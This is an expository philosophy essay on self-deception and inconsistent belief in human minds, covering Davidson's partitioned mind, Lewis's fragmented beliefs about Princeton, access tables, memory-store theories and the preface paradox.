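Each part of the mind can be consistent only if everything the two parts share is consistent with "I will pass" and also with "I will fail". So what they share cannot logically imply either one. This is possible in Carlos's case, because people who have failed twice do sometimes pass, and his memories make failure probable without implying it. The requirement of total evidence would make him give up his hope, which is why Davidson says that Carlos has to keep this requirement away from the question. Because the word "bald" is vague, D, the bald man, can know how much hair he has and still tell himself that it is enough not to count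 as bald.

Ronald Reagan is a harder case because, if he remembered agreeing to send arms to Iran in exchange for hostages, that memory implied that he had agreed. The part of his mind that denied the deal could not contain the memory, so Davidson puts it in only one part. But the denying part would also have to lack everything else that would lead Reagan back to the memory, such as conversations about the deal or explanations of why the hostages came home. The parts can therefore share much less when the evidence is conclusive than when it is merely discouraging.

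The philosopher Christopher Cherniak suggested an ordinary reason why shared knowledge might fail to expose a contradiction. As Gibson explains, Cherniak began with the fact that people remember far more than they can think about at once. They usually notice that two beliefs conflict only if both come to mind together, which is less likely when the beliefs are stored in different compartments of memory. Cherniak allowed only limited separation, because he thought too much would fragment the mind. His explanation works well for facts someone learned years apart in different places, but less well for Carlos, because any mention of the test is likely to remind him of both his hopes and his failures. If the two beliefs still don't come to mind together, he must have some motive for keeping them apart, or else he doesn't really have both.

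### Where one part ends and another begins

If Davidson's boundary is just the place where reasons stop working, it can't explain why they stop there. Davidson comes close to accepting this in *Who is Fooled?*, where he says that accepting two contradictory propositions separately requires the idea of thoughts held apart, "or perhaps just" expresses it. If accepting them separately only expresses that idea, then calling a mind divided just describes someone who hasn't put two thoughts together. This makes partition harmless, but it also means that partition can't explain why the person failed to put them together.

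Henden describes two other ways of picking out the parts of a mind, both meant to make the parts explain something. The philosopher Sebastian Gardner (1993) organizes the parts around lasting goals. Attitudes that support one another tend to gather around a goal and, as they do, move further from attitudes they conflict with. Carlos hates to fail at anything, so his faith in his charm, his memories of past successes and his low opinion of examiners might form a cluster before he takes the test. The belief that he will pass would fit easily into this cluster, and the other attitudes would strengthen it.

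A boundary of this kind exists before the failure it is meant to explain, so it is more than a name for that failure. Henden objects that if minds consist of such clusters, they produce sensible behaviour too, so the clusters don't explain why a person's irrational desire defeats his wish to act on his judgement. This is a good objection to Gardner's account as an explanation of akrasia. The account does better with self-deception, because it would lead us to expect Carlos to deceive himself about his abilities more readily than about the weather. But we would have to identify his clusters from what he thinks on other occasions, not just from his belief about the test.

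David Pears (1984) gave the parts of the mind a much larger role. In his view, a wish can sometimes produce a belief without any division of the mind. We need a division when the person also has what Pears called a *cautionary belief*, which would normally stop him from forming the belief he wishes for. Carlos, for example, may believe that it would be irrational to expect to pass. Pears would explain why this cautionary belief fails to stop Carlos by placing it in a subsystem that wants him to be confident and therefore keeps it from the rest of him. The parts of the mind then deal with one another as people do, and one may mislead another.

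This explains why self-deceivers can be so skilful at avoiding the truth, but it brings back the little people Sartre objected to in Freud. It also threatens an infinite regress, since an inner agent clever enough to plan could presumably be irrational too, and would then have to be divided in turn. Henden adds that the account is circular. The subsystem is supposed to stop the warning from reaching the main part of the mind, but it is separate only because the warning fails to get there, so it would have to act before it existed.

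Davidson says the parts of the mind he describes need not be agents. Gibson thinks some of Davidson's wording suggests otherwise, because he describes the attitudes in one part as producing effects "on the principles of intentional actions". If part of Carlos arranged for him to meet encouraging people so that another part would cheer up, the part doing the arranging would be an agent by any ordinary standard. Davidson's best answer is that Carlos does the arranging himself, so no part of him has to plan without his knowledge. But Carlos then has to keep believing what he set out to believe, even though he knows why he arranged the meetings.

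Gozzano suggested comparing the whole person with an ideal instead of dividing him. In *不合理な信念はいかにして説明されるか*, Masako Ota, 太田 (2005), explains that we use charity to work out what someone with Carlos's evidence ought to believe, and call Carlos irrational where he differs from this model. We then need only one believer, without a second set of attitudes in which his hope looks reasonable. Ota objects that the model uses the interpreter's rules of inference. Someone who is certain that his lottery ticket will win, although he knows the odds, may be reasoning correctly by strange rules of his own. This is less of a problem for Carlos, who normally weighs evidence as we do. But the proposal only lets us identify his belief as irrational, not explain how he came to have it.

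### Carlos without a divided mind

John Heil thought we could explain this without partition as well. According to Ota, Heil's example was parents who keep believing their child is innocent of a crime despite strong evidence of guilt. The belief comforts them, and Heil counted this as a practical reason for holding it. Similarly, Carlos expects to pass because the thought of failing is unbearable. The wish that causes his belief is also a reason for it, though not evidence, so the wish and the belief can belong to one undivided mind.

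Ota thinks this also removes the dilemma. We can explain Carlos's belief by giving his practical reason for it, and still call the belief irrational because his evidence doesn't support it. But Davidson had already granted that Carlos has a reason to *want* the belief, and Carlos can't sensibly tell his instructor, "I'm going to pass, because it would upset me not to." Heil and Davidson could agree about everything that happens in Carlos's mind and still disagree about whether to call his wish a reason.

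Amen defends partition on other grounds. He argues that if two conflicting attitudes were active in one undivided mind, they would belong to the same web of beliefs, and we would have to say that the person believed "*p* and not-*p*". Davidson thinks nobody can believe this, so Amen concludes that the mind must be divided. The argument assumes that people automatically combine all the beliefs in one web, but people often fail to do this simply because they have never thought about those beliefs together.

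Amen also rejects Heil's picture of Davidson's theory, in which two circles overlap and the troublesome desire lies in the overlap. He thinks a desire in the same part as the intention would cause the intention in the ordinary rational way, so he puts the desire and the intention in parts that don't overlap. This would make the theory simpler, but it is hard to reconcile with Davidson's view that the desire to move the branch belongs to both parts of the man's mind. Amen admits he isn't sure Davidson meant this.

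Alfred Mele did without the contradiction as well as the division. In *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001), he argued that the following conditions are enough for someone to deceive himself into believing something:

1. The belief is false.
2. He treats the relevant evidence in a biased way because of what he wants.
3. This biased treatment leads him to the belief.
4. The evidence he has supports the opposite better.

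None of these conditions requires Carlos to have ever believed the truth, or to have meant to deceive himself. He might take his instructor's sighs for tiredness, dwell on the one lesson that went well, and ask for advice only from friends who like him. If he then fails the test, he was self-deceived in thinking he would pass. But if he passes, his belief was true, so Mele would not call him deceived, however badly he reasoned.

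Davidson would ask why Carlos avoids the evidence if he doesn't believe it points to failure. A suspicion that it does seems to be enough to explain this. People go back to check that they locked the front door without believing they left it open. Carlos might likewise avoid his instructor because he is afraid of what he would hear.

Mark Johnston compares the process to a plant growing towards light, and on his account Carlos does even less. His anxiety about the test causes him to believe that he will pass, and he then feels better. Neither Carlos nor any part of him has planned this. He may still have registered the discouraging evidence, but the same sort of process can keep him from dwelling on it. Davidson would call this wishful thinking rather than self-deception, because he thinks a self-deceiver must act with the intention of producing the belief. But an observer may be unable to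 tell whether Carlos turned away from the evidence on purpose.

These philosophers attribute different things to Carlos. In Davidson's ordinary version of the story, he believes that he will pass and also knows that his evidence favours failure. Heil's account allows both attitudes but places them in an undivided mind. For Pears, most of Carlos is sincerely confident and a smaller part of him knows better. Mele's account requires only a false belief and biased thinking, and Johnston's requires only anxiety and the belief that relieves it. Kent Bach held that once Carlos has deceived himself, he can no longer really believe in the weight of the evidence against him. Davidson suggests that his disagreements with Pears and Bach may be partly about what to call self-deception. They wanted to know how people succeed in deceiving themselves, whereas he was looking for an inconsistency.

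The principle of charity supports Mele and Johnston here. If a single false belief and some anxiety can explain everything Carlos does, an interpreter who adds a contradictory belief makes him out to be less rational for no reason. Davidson therefore needs behaviour that a suspicion would not explain, and his description of Carlos doesn't clearly include any. If Carlos expects to pass but buys a bus pass for the following month, he may just be cautious. The Rat Man is a better example for Davidson, because he made elaborate plans to repay Lieutenant A although he knew that he owed him nothing. But he too might have been obeying his oath without believing that he owed the money.

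### A module that ignores the evidence

Vogel traces the whole difficulty to Davidson's assumption that a mental state can get its content only by fitting into a rational pattern. He imagines a man, Paul, who keeps choosing partners who make him miserable. Paul eventually realizes this and knows he could choose differently, but he does it again and can't say why. Vogel suggests that Paul thinks he is looking for a good relationship but is actually looking for the kind he is used to. The state that drives him represents something, but it got its content from a psychological mechanism rather than from his reasoning. In Vogel's view, Paul can't understand himself, but his mind isn't divided.

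If states can have content in this way, a mind might be much less rational than Davidson allows. Gibson tries to show that this is possible by describing Freud's id as a module that works like this:

1. A bodily need, such as hunger, produces a wish for satisfaction.
2. The wish produces a hallucination of being satisfied.
3. The hallucination produces a belief that the wish has come true.
4. The belief produces a feeling of satisfaction, and the wish dies down.

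The module is irrational when it is working normally. Gibson thinks this conflicts with three claims he finds in Davidson. The first is that every thinker has a basic capacity to reason well, so that mistakes come from something interfering with it. The second is that a part of the mind goes wrong only when another part interferes. The third is that a mind as a whole must be mostly rational. To challenge the third claim, Gibson supposes that the module develops in a baby before anything else that can think, so that for a while nearly all the baby's thinking would be irrational.

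Gibson's argument works only if he adds the belief in step 3. Gardner's version of Freud's theory leaves it out, because a hallucination might quiet the wish by itself and there is nothing else for a belief to explain. Gibson accepts that without it the module would not be irrational, since hallucinations and pleasant feelings neither follow nor break rules of reasoning.

One could reply that nothing inside a module is a belief. The philosopher Stephen Stich argued in 1978 that we should not count states as beliefs if people can't become conscious of them and can't combine them freely with their other beliefs. Gibson answers that many psychologists speak of beliefs in modules and don't seem confused. He also thinks Davidson can't rely on Stich's second condition, since the dispute is about whether beliefs must be connected in this way.

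A better reply is to ask what would make the state in step 3 a belief about being fed. If the module is all there is to the baby's mind, the state occurs only when the baby is hungry, and it only produces a pleasant feeling. We could explain everything equally well by calling it relief. Even Fodor, who thinks a belief can have its content without support from other beliefs, would have trouble here, because on his account a thought about food is one that food would cause. Gibson suggests that the baby's concepts might be innate, but that doesn't explain why this state involves the concept of being fed. If the same state also occurs when the baby really has been fed, we have more reason to call it a belief about food. But then the baby can respond to the facts, and its mind contains more than the module.

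In an adult, the module would exist alongside thousands of reasonable beliefs about food and hunger, which could help give its states their content. But such a mind would be mostly rational, so it would fit the claim that minds must be mostly rational. The reply therefore preserves charity as a rule about whole minds.

It gives less support to Davidson's partition of the mind. In the adult's module, a wish regularly causes a belief without being a reason for it, and without interference from any other part of the mind. Davidson divided the mind because he thought such causes could operate only between separate parts. He could draw another boundary inside the module, between the wish and the belief, but the only grounds for drawing it there would be that the wish is not a reason for the belief.

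## Belief stored in separate fragments

Carlos has a motive for keeping his two beliefs about the driving test apart, but people also contradict themselves on subjects where they have nothing to gain. David Lewis gave an example from his own life in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true. A street within 20 degrees of east–west and a railway within 20 degrees of north–south differ in direction by at least 50 degrees.

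Lewis had never put the three beliefs together; he wasn't protecting himself from a painful thought. He said his system of beliefs was broken into overlapping fragments, which came into action in different situations and never all at once. Other philosophers have since developed this into a general account of belief, in which a mind can be divided even if the person has no wish to keep the beliefs apart.

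### Two maps of Princeton

Lewis and the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker described beliefs using *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things might be. On this model, a person's belief state is the set of worlds she has not ruled out, and she believes whatever is true in all of them. When Ben reads the email about the bridge, he rules out the worlds in which the bridge is open. A person uses the set like a map to guide her actions.

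No single set of possible worlds can represent what Lewis believed about Princeton. If we keep only the worlds in which the street runs east–west, the railway runs north–south, and the two are parallel, none are left. An empty set is useless as a map. It would also make Lewis believe everything, since any statement is trivially true in every world in an empty set.

Degrees of belief don't help much. A *credence function* gives each proposition a number from 0 to 1 for the person's confidence in it, and it is coherent if the numbers obey the laws of probability. At most two of Lewis's three beliefs can be true, so his credences in them can't add up to more than 2 if they are coherent. He could coherently be two-thirds confident of each, but not 90 per cent.

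We could drop the demand for consistency and let one belief state contain all three. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Andy Egan argues that this would get Lewis's behaviour wrong. Egan imagines Lewis being asked which way is north. On Nassau Street he points across the street, and on the train he points along the tracks. In both places he says that the street and the railway are parallel, and he walks at right angles to them to get from one to the other. Someone who thought Princeton had an impossible layout might give up or pick directions at random, but Lewis finds his way confidently, using one consistent map on the street and a different one at the railway. Egan therefore thinks we should stop assuming that a person has only one map.

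Using two sets of worlds solves the problem. The street and the railway both run east–west in every world in one set, and north–south in every world in the other. They are parallel in every world in both sets, so the belief that they are parallel guides Lewis wherever he is. There is no world in either set where all three beliefs are true, so he never believes their conjunction, and agglomeration fails.

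As with Juliet, a change of mind can't explain every case, even if Lewis might seem to change his mind whenever he walks to the station. In Egan's version of an example from Stalnaker, Ron plays expert chess in a common room while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice about their own games. We need one set of beliefs to explain his moves and another to explain his advice, and he has both at once. So fragments must correspond to tasks as well as to times or places.

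The same idea covers people who don't contradict themselves. Egan describes a woman, Lucille, who can't name the youngest child in *The Sound of Music* but answers "Yes, of course" when asked whether it was Gretl. He also describes a friend who went upstairs to check his email on the computer after a power cut turned off his television. The friend knew that computers need electricity, just as Ben knew the bridge was closed, but didn't use this knowledge when he needed it.

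### Access tables

Listing the fragments of someone's beliefs doesn't show when they use each one. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, imagine a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. A second witness does the opposite. It is equally true of both witnesses that they believe the culprit had a beard and believe he didn't, but the police would arrest different people depending on which witness viewed the line-up.

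Elga and Rayo therefore describe a state of mind with an *access table*. Each row pairs a *choice condition*, a type of situation in which the person has something to decide, with a credence function that contains the information available to her there. The rational act in a given condition is the one with the highest expected utility according to that row's credence function. To find an act's expected utility, we multiply how good its result would be in each possible world by her credence in that world, and add up the products.

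We can make a similar table for Lewis with invented numbers. Suppose that walking north is worth 10 to him and walking in any other direction is worth nothing. Suppose also, for simplicity, that he thinks the street and the railway either both run east–west or both run north–south. Once he has decided whether to follow the street or railway he is on or to leave it, he knows which way to turn.

| Choice condition | Credence that both run east–west | Credence that both run north–south | Expected utility of following the line | Expected utility of leaving it at a right angle | Choice |
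|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Nassau Street, wanting to go north | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | Leaves the street |
| At the railway, wanting to go north | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | Follows the tracks |

Each row is coherent, and each choice is sensible given the credences in its row. The inconsistency appears only when we compare the rows. Lewis thinks throughout that the street and the railway are parallel, so the two directions he takes to be north are 90 degrees apart and cannot both be right. In fact both are wrong, because the street and the railway run roughly northeast–southwest.

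A friend could make money from this. On Nassau Street, she offers Lewis an $8 ticket that pays $10 if the street runs east–west. He is 90 per cent confident that it does, so he values the ticket at $9 and buys it. At the railway, she offers him another $8 ticket, which pays $10 if the street runs north–south. There he values that ticket at $9 too, so he buys it. He has spent $16, and at most one ticket can pay, so he is certain to lose at least $6. The trick works only if the second offer doesn't remind him of the first.

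A person's attention helps to determine which row she is in, so reminders matter. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in the letters "MT". Many people who can spell "dreamt" are stuck for a while, but they would answer immediately if someone asked whether "dreamt" ends in "MT". Mentioning the word gives them access to information they already had. When they finally think of the word themselves, they can use the same information to answer the original question.

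This model also relaxes the usual demand for coherence. In standard decision theory, if one statement follows from another, a person must be at least as confident of the conclusion as of the premise, even if the proof is a thousand pages long. Limiting this rule to obvious steps would be more realistic, but it would still cover long proofs made up entirely of such steps. As Bjerring and Tang (2023) explain in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, a credence function that respects each step respects the whole proof. In later work, Elga and Rayo let different rows disagree and require only that each row respect the obvious connections between sentences the person is attending to in that condition. For example, someone who is attending to both "It is sunny and windy" and "It is sunny" should not be more confident of the first.

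Elga and Rayo deny that a high credence in one row of the table is enough for belief. If it were, Lewis would believe both that Nassau Street runs east–west and that it runs north–south, since each has a high credence in one of his rows. But when someone can't think of "dreamt", the row that guides him gives a low credence to its being an English word with that spelling, and therefore a high credence to the opposite, which he surely doesn't believe. They suggest attributing a belief only when the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people expect of someone who has it, which is close to Schwitzgebel's view. So we can know exactly how Lewis will act in each place and still have no neat answer to whether he has two contradictory beliefs.

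### Stores in memory

Elga and Rayo read a person's fragments off her behaviour and say nothing about how her brain produces it. Two creatures with completely different brains could have the same access table. Joseph Bendaña and Eric Mandelbaum, in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, propose instead that fragments are separate stores in human memory. They are arguing against the picture of a single "web of belief", in which people use everything they believe at once and any change spreads to the rest. They make five claims:

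1. People store information in separate structures, which they can open independently.
2. A contradiction inside one store sets off a process that removes it, but a contradiction between two stores need not.
3. New information normally changes only the store that is open at the time.
4. Several stores can contain copies of the same belief.
5. The more copies there are of a belief, the harder it is to change.

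Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that a store usually has a heading for the place where the person learned its contents. If you learn the word "pusillanimous" in a café, you will remember it more easily when you are there or when someone mentions the café. If no heading fits what you are looking for, you try a heading for something else you have noticed, then a store you opened recently, and finally the largest store. They offer these rules as a hypothesis.

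Bendaña and Mandelbaum draw some of their evidence from conditioning. A dog that has learned in one room to expect food when a bell rings can unlearn this in another room, where the bell rings and no food comes. Back in the first room, it salivates at the bell again. Something similar happens with people. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think this is because the unlearning changed only the store for the second room. But a dog's salivating may not show that it believes anything, so this is better evidence about learning in general than about belief.

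A memory experiment by Hupbach and colleagues comes closer. People memorized twenty everyday objects from a blue basket and later learned a second set laid out on a table. Before learning the second set, one group went back to the original room and talked about the first session. When these people later tried to recall the first set, they often included objects from the second, but they did not include objects from the first when recalling the second. People who had no reminder mixed up the sets much less. We would expect this if the reminder opened the first store and the new objects went into it.

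Vul and Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked them again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess, especially after the longer delay. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the guesses drew on different stores and so had partly independent errors. But someone with a single large store might also retrieve different information from it each time.

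An access table and a theory of memory stores give different predictions about Lewis. We can use the table to predict many choices he has not yet made, such as where on Nassau Street he would look for the sunset, but not what would happen if a friend there started talking about the train. Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect the conversation to open his railway store while the street store is still open. They think two open stores merge when they conflict, and the person deletes the weaker belief or moves it elsewhere. They also expect that features of his surroundings unrelated to the question can change his answer.

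When Lewis eventually noticed the inconsistency, he gave up both of his beliefs about direction instead of keeping the stronger one, and concluded that the street and the railway run northeast–southwest. Deleting one belief would not produce this conclusion, so he must have done further thinking or looked at a map.

### Fragments and Davidson's parts

Like the parts of Carlos's mind, Lewis's fragments are each more consistent than the whole, and they share most of their contents. But Carlos separates his beliefs because he hates to fail, and Lewis had no such motive. Davidson required the division to have a mental cause, such as the desire that sent the man on the tram back to the park, though the person need not want the division itself. Lewis's beliefs could stay separate merely because he never had occasion to compare them.

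Bendaña and Mandelbaum do give motives some role. They think that being aware of a contradiction is unpleasant, and that people sometimes relieve the discomfort by moving one of the beliefs to a different store, where it is less likely to come to mind. This resembles Davidson's account of Carlos, whose wish to feel better keeps two attitudes apart.

The parts of the mind also affect each other differently in Davidson's and Lewis's cases. In Davidson's account, Carlos's awareness of the evidence against him keeps him working to believe that he will pass, whereas Lewis's belief about the railway neither produced nor protected his belief about the street. We could make an access table for D, the bald man. In it, he would be confident that he has plenty of hair when he talks about his looks, and confident that he is bald when he chooses where to stand. The table would predict both what he says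 and his fuss about the lighting, but it would leave out Davidson's claim that D believes he is not bald *because* he believes that he is.

Interpretation also plays a smaller role if fragments are stores in memory. Davidson's interpreter looks for consistency in the whole person and divides him only when she has to. Elga and Rayo suggest finding someone's access table by adapting Lewis's method of radical interpretation and also requiring the table to be reasonably systematic. They allow that a table may just be a useful model, with no fact about which table the person really has. If Bendaña and Mandelbaum are right, there is such a fact. An interpreter could describe Lewis perfectly well with two fragments and still be wrong if he actually had five stores.

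### Does it explain anything?

Davidson's partition was criticised for only restating what it should explain, and Aaron Norby makes the same criticism of fragments in *Against fragmentation*. In his example, a man called Magellan makes Lewis's mistake about Apple Street and Banana Street. A supporter of fragments would say that Magellan acts as if Apple Street runs north–south whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. But if "active" just means that the fragment is guiding his behaviour, this explanation amounts to saying that he acts as if the street runs north–south when he acts as if it does.

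Psychologists could make the claim informative by finding out what brings a belief to mind. They already know, for example, that people remember things more easily if they have recalled them recently, and that the letters "Sal" may help someone remember the capital of Oregon. Norby replies that these discoveries would explain Magellan's behaviour without fragments.

Egan partly agrees. In his *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021), he warns that we can always match information to situations in a way that fits whatever a person does. If a man pointed in a random direction at every street corner, we could attribute to him a different map for each corner.

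Elga and Rayo respond that the conditions in a table must be fine enough to account for most of the person's rational behaviour, but coarse enough to describe it systematically. Lewis's table meets this standard, since its two rows cover any number of choices about walking, pointing and giving directions. It could also turn out to be false, because Lewis might point along Nassau Street tomorrow when asked for north. The random man's table would be as long as the list of his answers and would not help us predict the next one. This is a good reply to the charge of triviality, but it doesn't explain the boundary between the two rows.

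Elga and Rayo also argue that any rival theory must specify conditions in some way. Their example is Jack, who can give his neighbour's apartment number if he hears her name, but can't give her name if he hears the number. Even if we say that Jack has only a memory, which becomes a belief when he recalls it, we still have to specify when he recalls it to predict which question he can answer. Norby could accept this, since he objects to the fragments and not to the conditions.

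Norby also objects that a theory of fragments would count too many states as beliefs. He thinks the only general connection it can draw between fragments and behaviour is that a person who believes something acts as if it were true in *some* circumstances. But people also do this with things they don't believe. Suppose a friend says that the man with the gold tooth stole her hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but you talk as if it were to avoid interrupting her. Norby doubts that the theory can distinguish this from belief by its role in behaviour.

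We can see the difference by looking beyond the conversation. If the friend offered you a bet that the tooth was gold, you would turn it down, even in the middle of her story. Lewis, on Nassau Street, would have bet that the street ran east–west. When he used that map, he used it for every decision he made there, whereas you talk as if the tooth were gold only to be polite. The distinction is less clear for a fragment like the one behind Ron's advice, which guides only what he says.

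Memory stores are less open to the charge of circularity, because each has a heading and a history that psychologists could discover without observing the behaviour they want to explain. But such stores may not exist. Norby points out that memories of animals seem to belong to a single system in the brain, yet a picture of an octopus may remind someone of octopuses and not of spiders. That person could then believe that octopuses have eight legs, that they are not arachnids, and that every eight-legged creature is an arachnid, and never notice the inconsistency. To put these beliefs in separate stores, we would have to divide the system further, perhaps until each belief had its own store.

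*Belief Fragments and Mental Files* describes the resulting dilemma: fragments may turn out to be either "explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted". *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* similarly argues that if beliefs are stored representations, people are inconsistent because they have limited access to them, not because the beliefs are fragmented. Bendaña and Mandelbaum themselves see no important difference between having two stores and having one store that a person can only half search at any moment, and they admit they have no idea how to tell a badly organized memory from a bad search. If they are right, the evidence supports limited access much more strongly than it supports separate stores.

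### Too much logic in each fragment

Stalnaker used fragments to address a further problem with the possible-worlds model of belief. If a conclusion follows from what someone believes, it is true in every world where her beliefs are true, so on this model she already believes it. A student who believed the axioms of arithmetic would believe every theorem. Stalnaker said that when people seem not to know a mathematical truth, they actually don't know that a certain sentence expresses a truth. He added that the information they would need to work this out may be scattered across several fragments.

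Bjerring and Tang argue that the problem recurs inside each fragment. Suppose that in one fragment a student knows that certain sentences are true and knows a rule for deriving new sentences from true ones. In every world in that fragment, the sentences are true and the rule holds, so whatever she could derive in one step is also true. The same argument applies to each further step, so she knows everything she could ever derive with the rule, however long it would take her. The same reasoning applies to the rows of an access table, since each has a coherent credence function.

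One could reply that nobody ever has the premises and the rule in the same fragment. Bjerring and Tang think that minds this fragmented could not make even the simplest inferences, and that there is no independent evidence that such minds exist. The philosopher Zeynep Soysal, quoted in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, gives the example of a chess player who has the rules and the position of every piece in mind together and still does not see the winning move.

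Elga and Rayo could say instead that the conclusion is not salient to the student, so her credences don't have to respect the step that leads to it. But if she is attending to "It is sunny", "It is windy" and the rule for joining sentences with "and", it is hard to see why the next sentence she could build from them would not be salient too. She does stop building sentences at some point, but Bjerring and Tang don't see how salience can explain where she stops.

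*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* offers a simpler explanation, that thinking takes work. It describes a machine that receives two formulas and has a limited time to transform the first into the second by a rule. The machine might get from *a* to *b* in time, and from *b* to *c*, but not from *a* to *c*. It has no internal divisions and fails because it is slow. This fits Harman's point that a finite mind can't draw every conclusion that follows from its beliefs.

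The same paper applies this objection to Lewis. In every world in his Nassau Street fragment, the street runs east–west and the railway runs parallel to it, so when he is on the street he should be ready to deny that the railway runs north–south. But if someone there had asked him, he might well have said that it does. We could add a row to his table for questions about the railway that he hears on Nassau Street. One extra row does little harm, but if every awkward question needs its own row, Norby's complaint becomes much stronger.

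This objection mostly doesn't apply to Bendaña and Mandelbaum's view. They treat beliefs as stored representations and require only that a store not contain both a belief and its explicit negation. A store can contain "The street runs east–west" and "The railway is parallel to the street" without containing anything that follows from them. The objection therefore counts more against using possible worlds to model belief than against dividing the mind. But it does show that people can fail to combine two beliefs even when no division in the mind separates them.

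### Must fragments agree?

By Elga and Rayo's rule, Lewis made no mistake in buying either of his friend's tickets, since each was a good buy given the credences he had when he bought it. If he was irrational, he must have broken a norm that applies to his fragments together. Bendaña (2024), in *Fragmentation and Some Applications*, points out that if there are no such norms, having fragmented beliefs is never irrational, however badly the fragments conflict. He thinks there are compelling examples of norms between fragments, but that accepting them means giving up the idea that such norms are impersonal.

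In *Seeing and believing* (2008), Egan argues that being fragmented can be better than making all one's fragments agree, even for someone with unlimited time and memory. Some of our ways of forming beliefs, perhaps including perception, may be unreliable and hard to switch off. If we can't help forming a false belief, it will do less damage in a fragment that guides only some of our behaviour. If the evidence supports *p*, someone who believes *p* in one fragment and has no opinion in another is responding to the evidence better than someone who consistently believes not-*p*.

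This shows that agreement isn't always worth having, but it doesn't excuse Lewis, who had no faulty belief to contain. Egan also describes a different kind of fault, in which a father keeps working because his promise to collect his children from school has slipped his mind. Working may be the best choice given the information he is using, but he ought to be using what he knows about the promise. He can be at fault in this way even if none of his beliefs conflict. But it is not a fault to ignore everything one knows about New Brunswick while driving around Baltimore.

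A norm requiring people to use the information relevant to their decision would explain both verdicts. It resembles Davidson's requirement of total evidence, which also can't be satisfied one fragment at a time, because evidence in one fragment may bear on a belief in another. Lewis would not have to search his memory for contradictions whenever he went for a walk. But he would have to use his belief about the railway when betting on the direction of Nassau Street, because it was relevant to the bet and he could have remembered it if he had stopped to think.

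## How much coherence a believer needs

Davidson and Lewis both divided the mind to allow for inconsistent beliefs, because they expected each part to be mostly or wholly consistent. If a believer needs less coherence than that, some people may be able to hold inconsistent beliefs without any division. The best-known candidate is an author who has no painful thought to avoid and knows that her beliefs are inconsistent.

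### The author who expects mistakes

Authors often admit in a preface that their book contains errors. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, quotes the mathematician R. L. Wilder, who thanked his colleagues in 1952 and added that the book's errors were there "only in spite of their wise counsel". Makinson thought that such admissions are often sincere rather than merely polite. An author believes each statement in her book, but she also has good reason to believe that at least one is false, because readers found mistakes in her earlier books. She knows that these beliefs cannot all be true.

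Suppose the book makes 200 claims, she is 99 per cent sure of each, and the claims are independent, so that a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. The probability that all of them are true is then 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. She should be about 87 per cent sure that the book contains a mistake, and should expect about two. These degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, unlike those of the bald man D.

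The author's inconsistency appears only when we ask what she believes outright. Suppose, for simplicity, that being 85 per cent sure of something is enough to believe it. She then believes each of her 200 claims, and she also believes that at least one of them is false. She believes the conjunction of any 16 claims, which has a probability of just over 85 per cent, but not of any 17. If she had to believe every conjunction of her beliefs, she would have to believe that all 200 claims were true, although she thinks this only 13 per cent likely. This would contradict what she says in the preface.

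So she can reasonably keep all her beliefs only if agglomeration fails as a norm as well as a description. Under that norm, D should consider his two beliefs together and give one up. The author has already considered hers together, and there is no particular one she ought to give up.

Makinson suggested that each of her beliefs is rational but the set is not, and that she would have to change the set to make it rational. He admitted that this might be unwelcome, and it is hard to see what change would be an improvement. If she dropped the preface claim, she would be ignoring her own record. If she dropped enough of the other claims to be confident that the rest were all true, she would lose well over a hundred beliefs, nearly all of them true.

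Johnston takes from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson the idea of a *global* preface paradox, which extends the problem beyond authors to anyone with a wide enough range of well-supported beliefs. Such a person has good reason to think that at least one of those beliefs is false, because some evidence is misleading and everyone makes mistakes. If consistency were a strict requirement, nearly everyone would have to give up beliefs they have good evidence for. Johnston thinks this would leave people with too few beliefs to reason well.

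Davidson could accept much of this, since he required only that people be largely consistent, and the author would be entirely consistent without the preface claim. But he also thought that a person with contradictory beliefs could not survey them all without losing at least one. He was talking about pairs like D's. The point doesn't extend to every inconsistent set, because the author surveys all her beliefs and keeps them. She also doesn't need a boundary in her mind to separate the preface claim from the claims in the rest of the book.

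Her case supports Davidson's distinction between believing two things separately and believing their conjunction, since she relies on a similar distinction, but it doesn't help D. If *n* beliefs are inconsistent, at least one must be false, so a person's average confidence in them can't coherently exceed (*n* − 1)/*n*. This limit is about 99.5 per cent for the author's 201 beliefs, 67 per cent for Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton, and only 50 per cent for a belief and its negation. The author can be nearly certain of each of her beliefs because the necessary doubt is divided among so many, whereas D has only two.

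### An author with everything in view

Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, denies that the author, whom he calls Anna, has inconsistent beliefs. Her beliefs may or may not form a single system in which all of them are always available to her. If they don't, she is an ordinary person who can't remember a whole book at once, and Lai thinks the demand for consistency doesn't apply to her because it assumes a single system. If they do, she has a perfect memory and unlimited powers of reasoning. Lai argues that she would then have no grounds for saying that one of her claims is false, having just answered "yes" when asked about each in turn.

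The first half of this argument shows that Anna needn't follow a rule, but it doesn't show that her beliefs are consistent. Whether they can all be true depends on their content, not on how she stores them. The idea is still partly right. If we remove any one of her 201 beliefs, the rest can all be true, because the missing claim might be the false one. Since Anna can't think of the whole book at once, the beliefs she has in mind at any moment will never conflict. But she can know that her claims conflict with the preface without listing them, because the preface refers to all of them at once.

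The second half fails if we give Anna everything that Lai imagines. Suppose her 200 claims are dates, and she can see them all at once on one sheet of paper, with all her evidence beside them. She remembers everything and never makes a mistake in logic. She could still have relied on a forged letter or a careless clerk, so she is 99 per cent sure of each date and should expect about two of them to be wrong.

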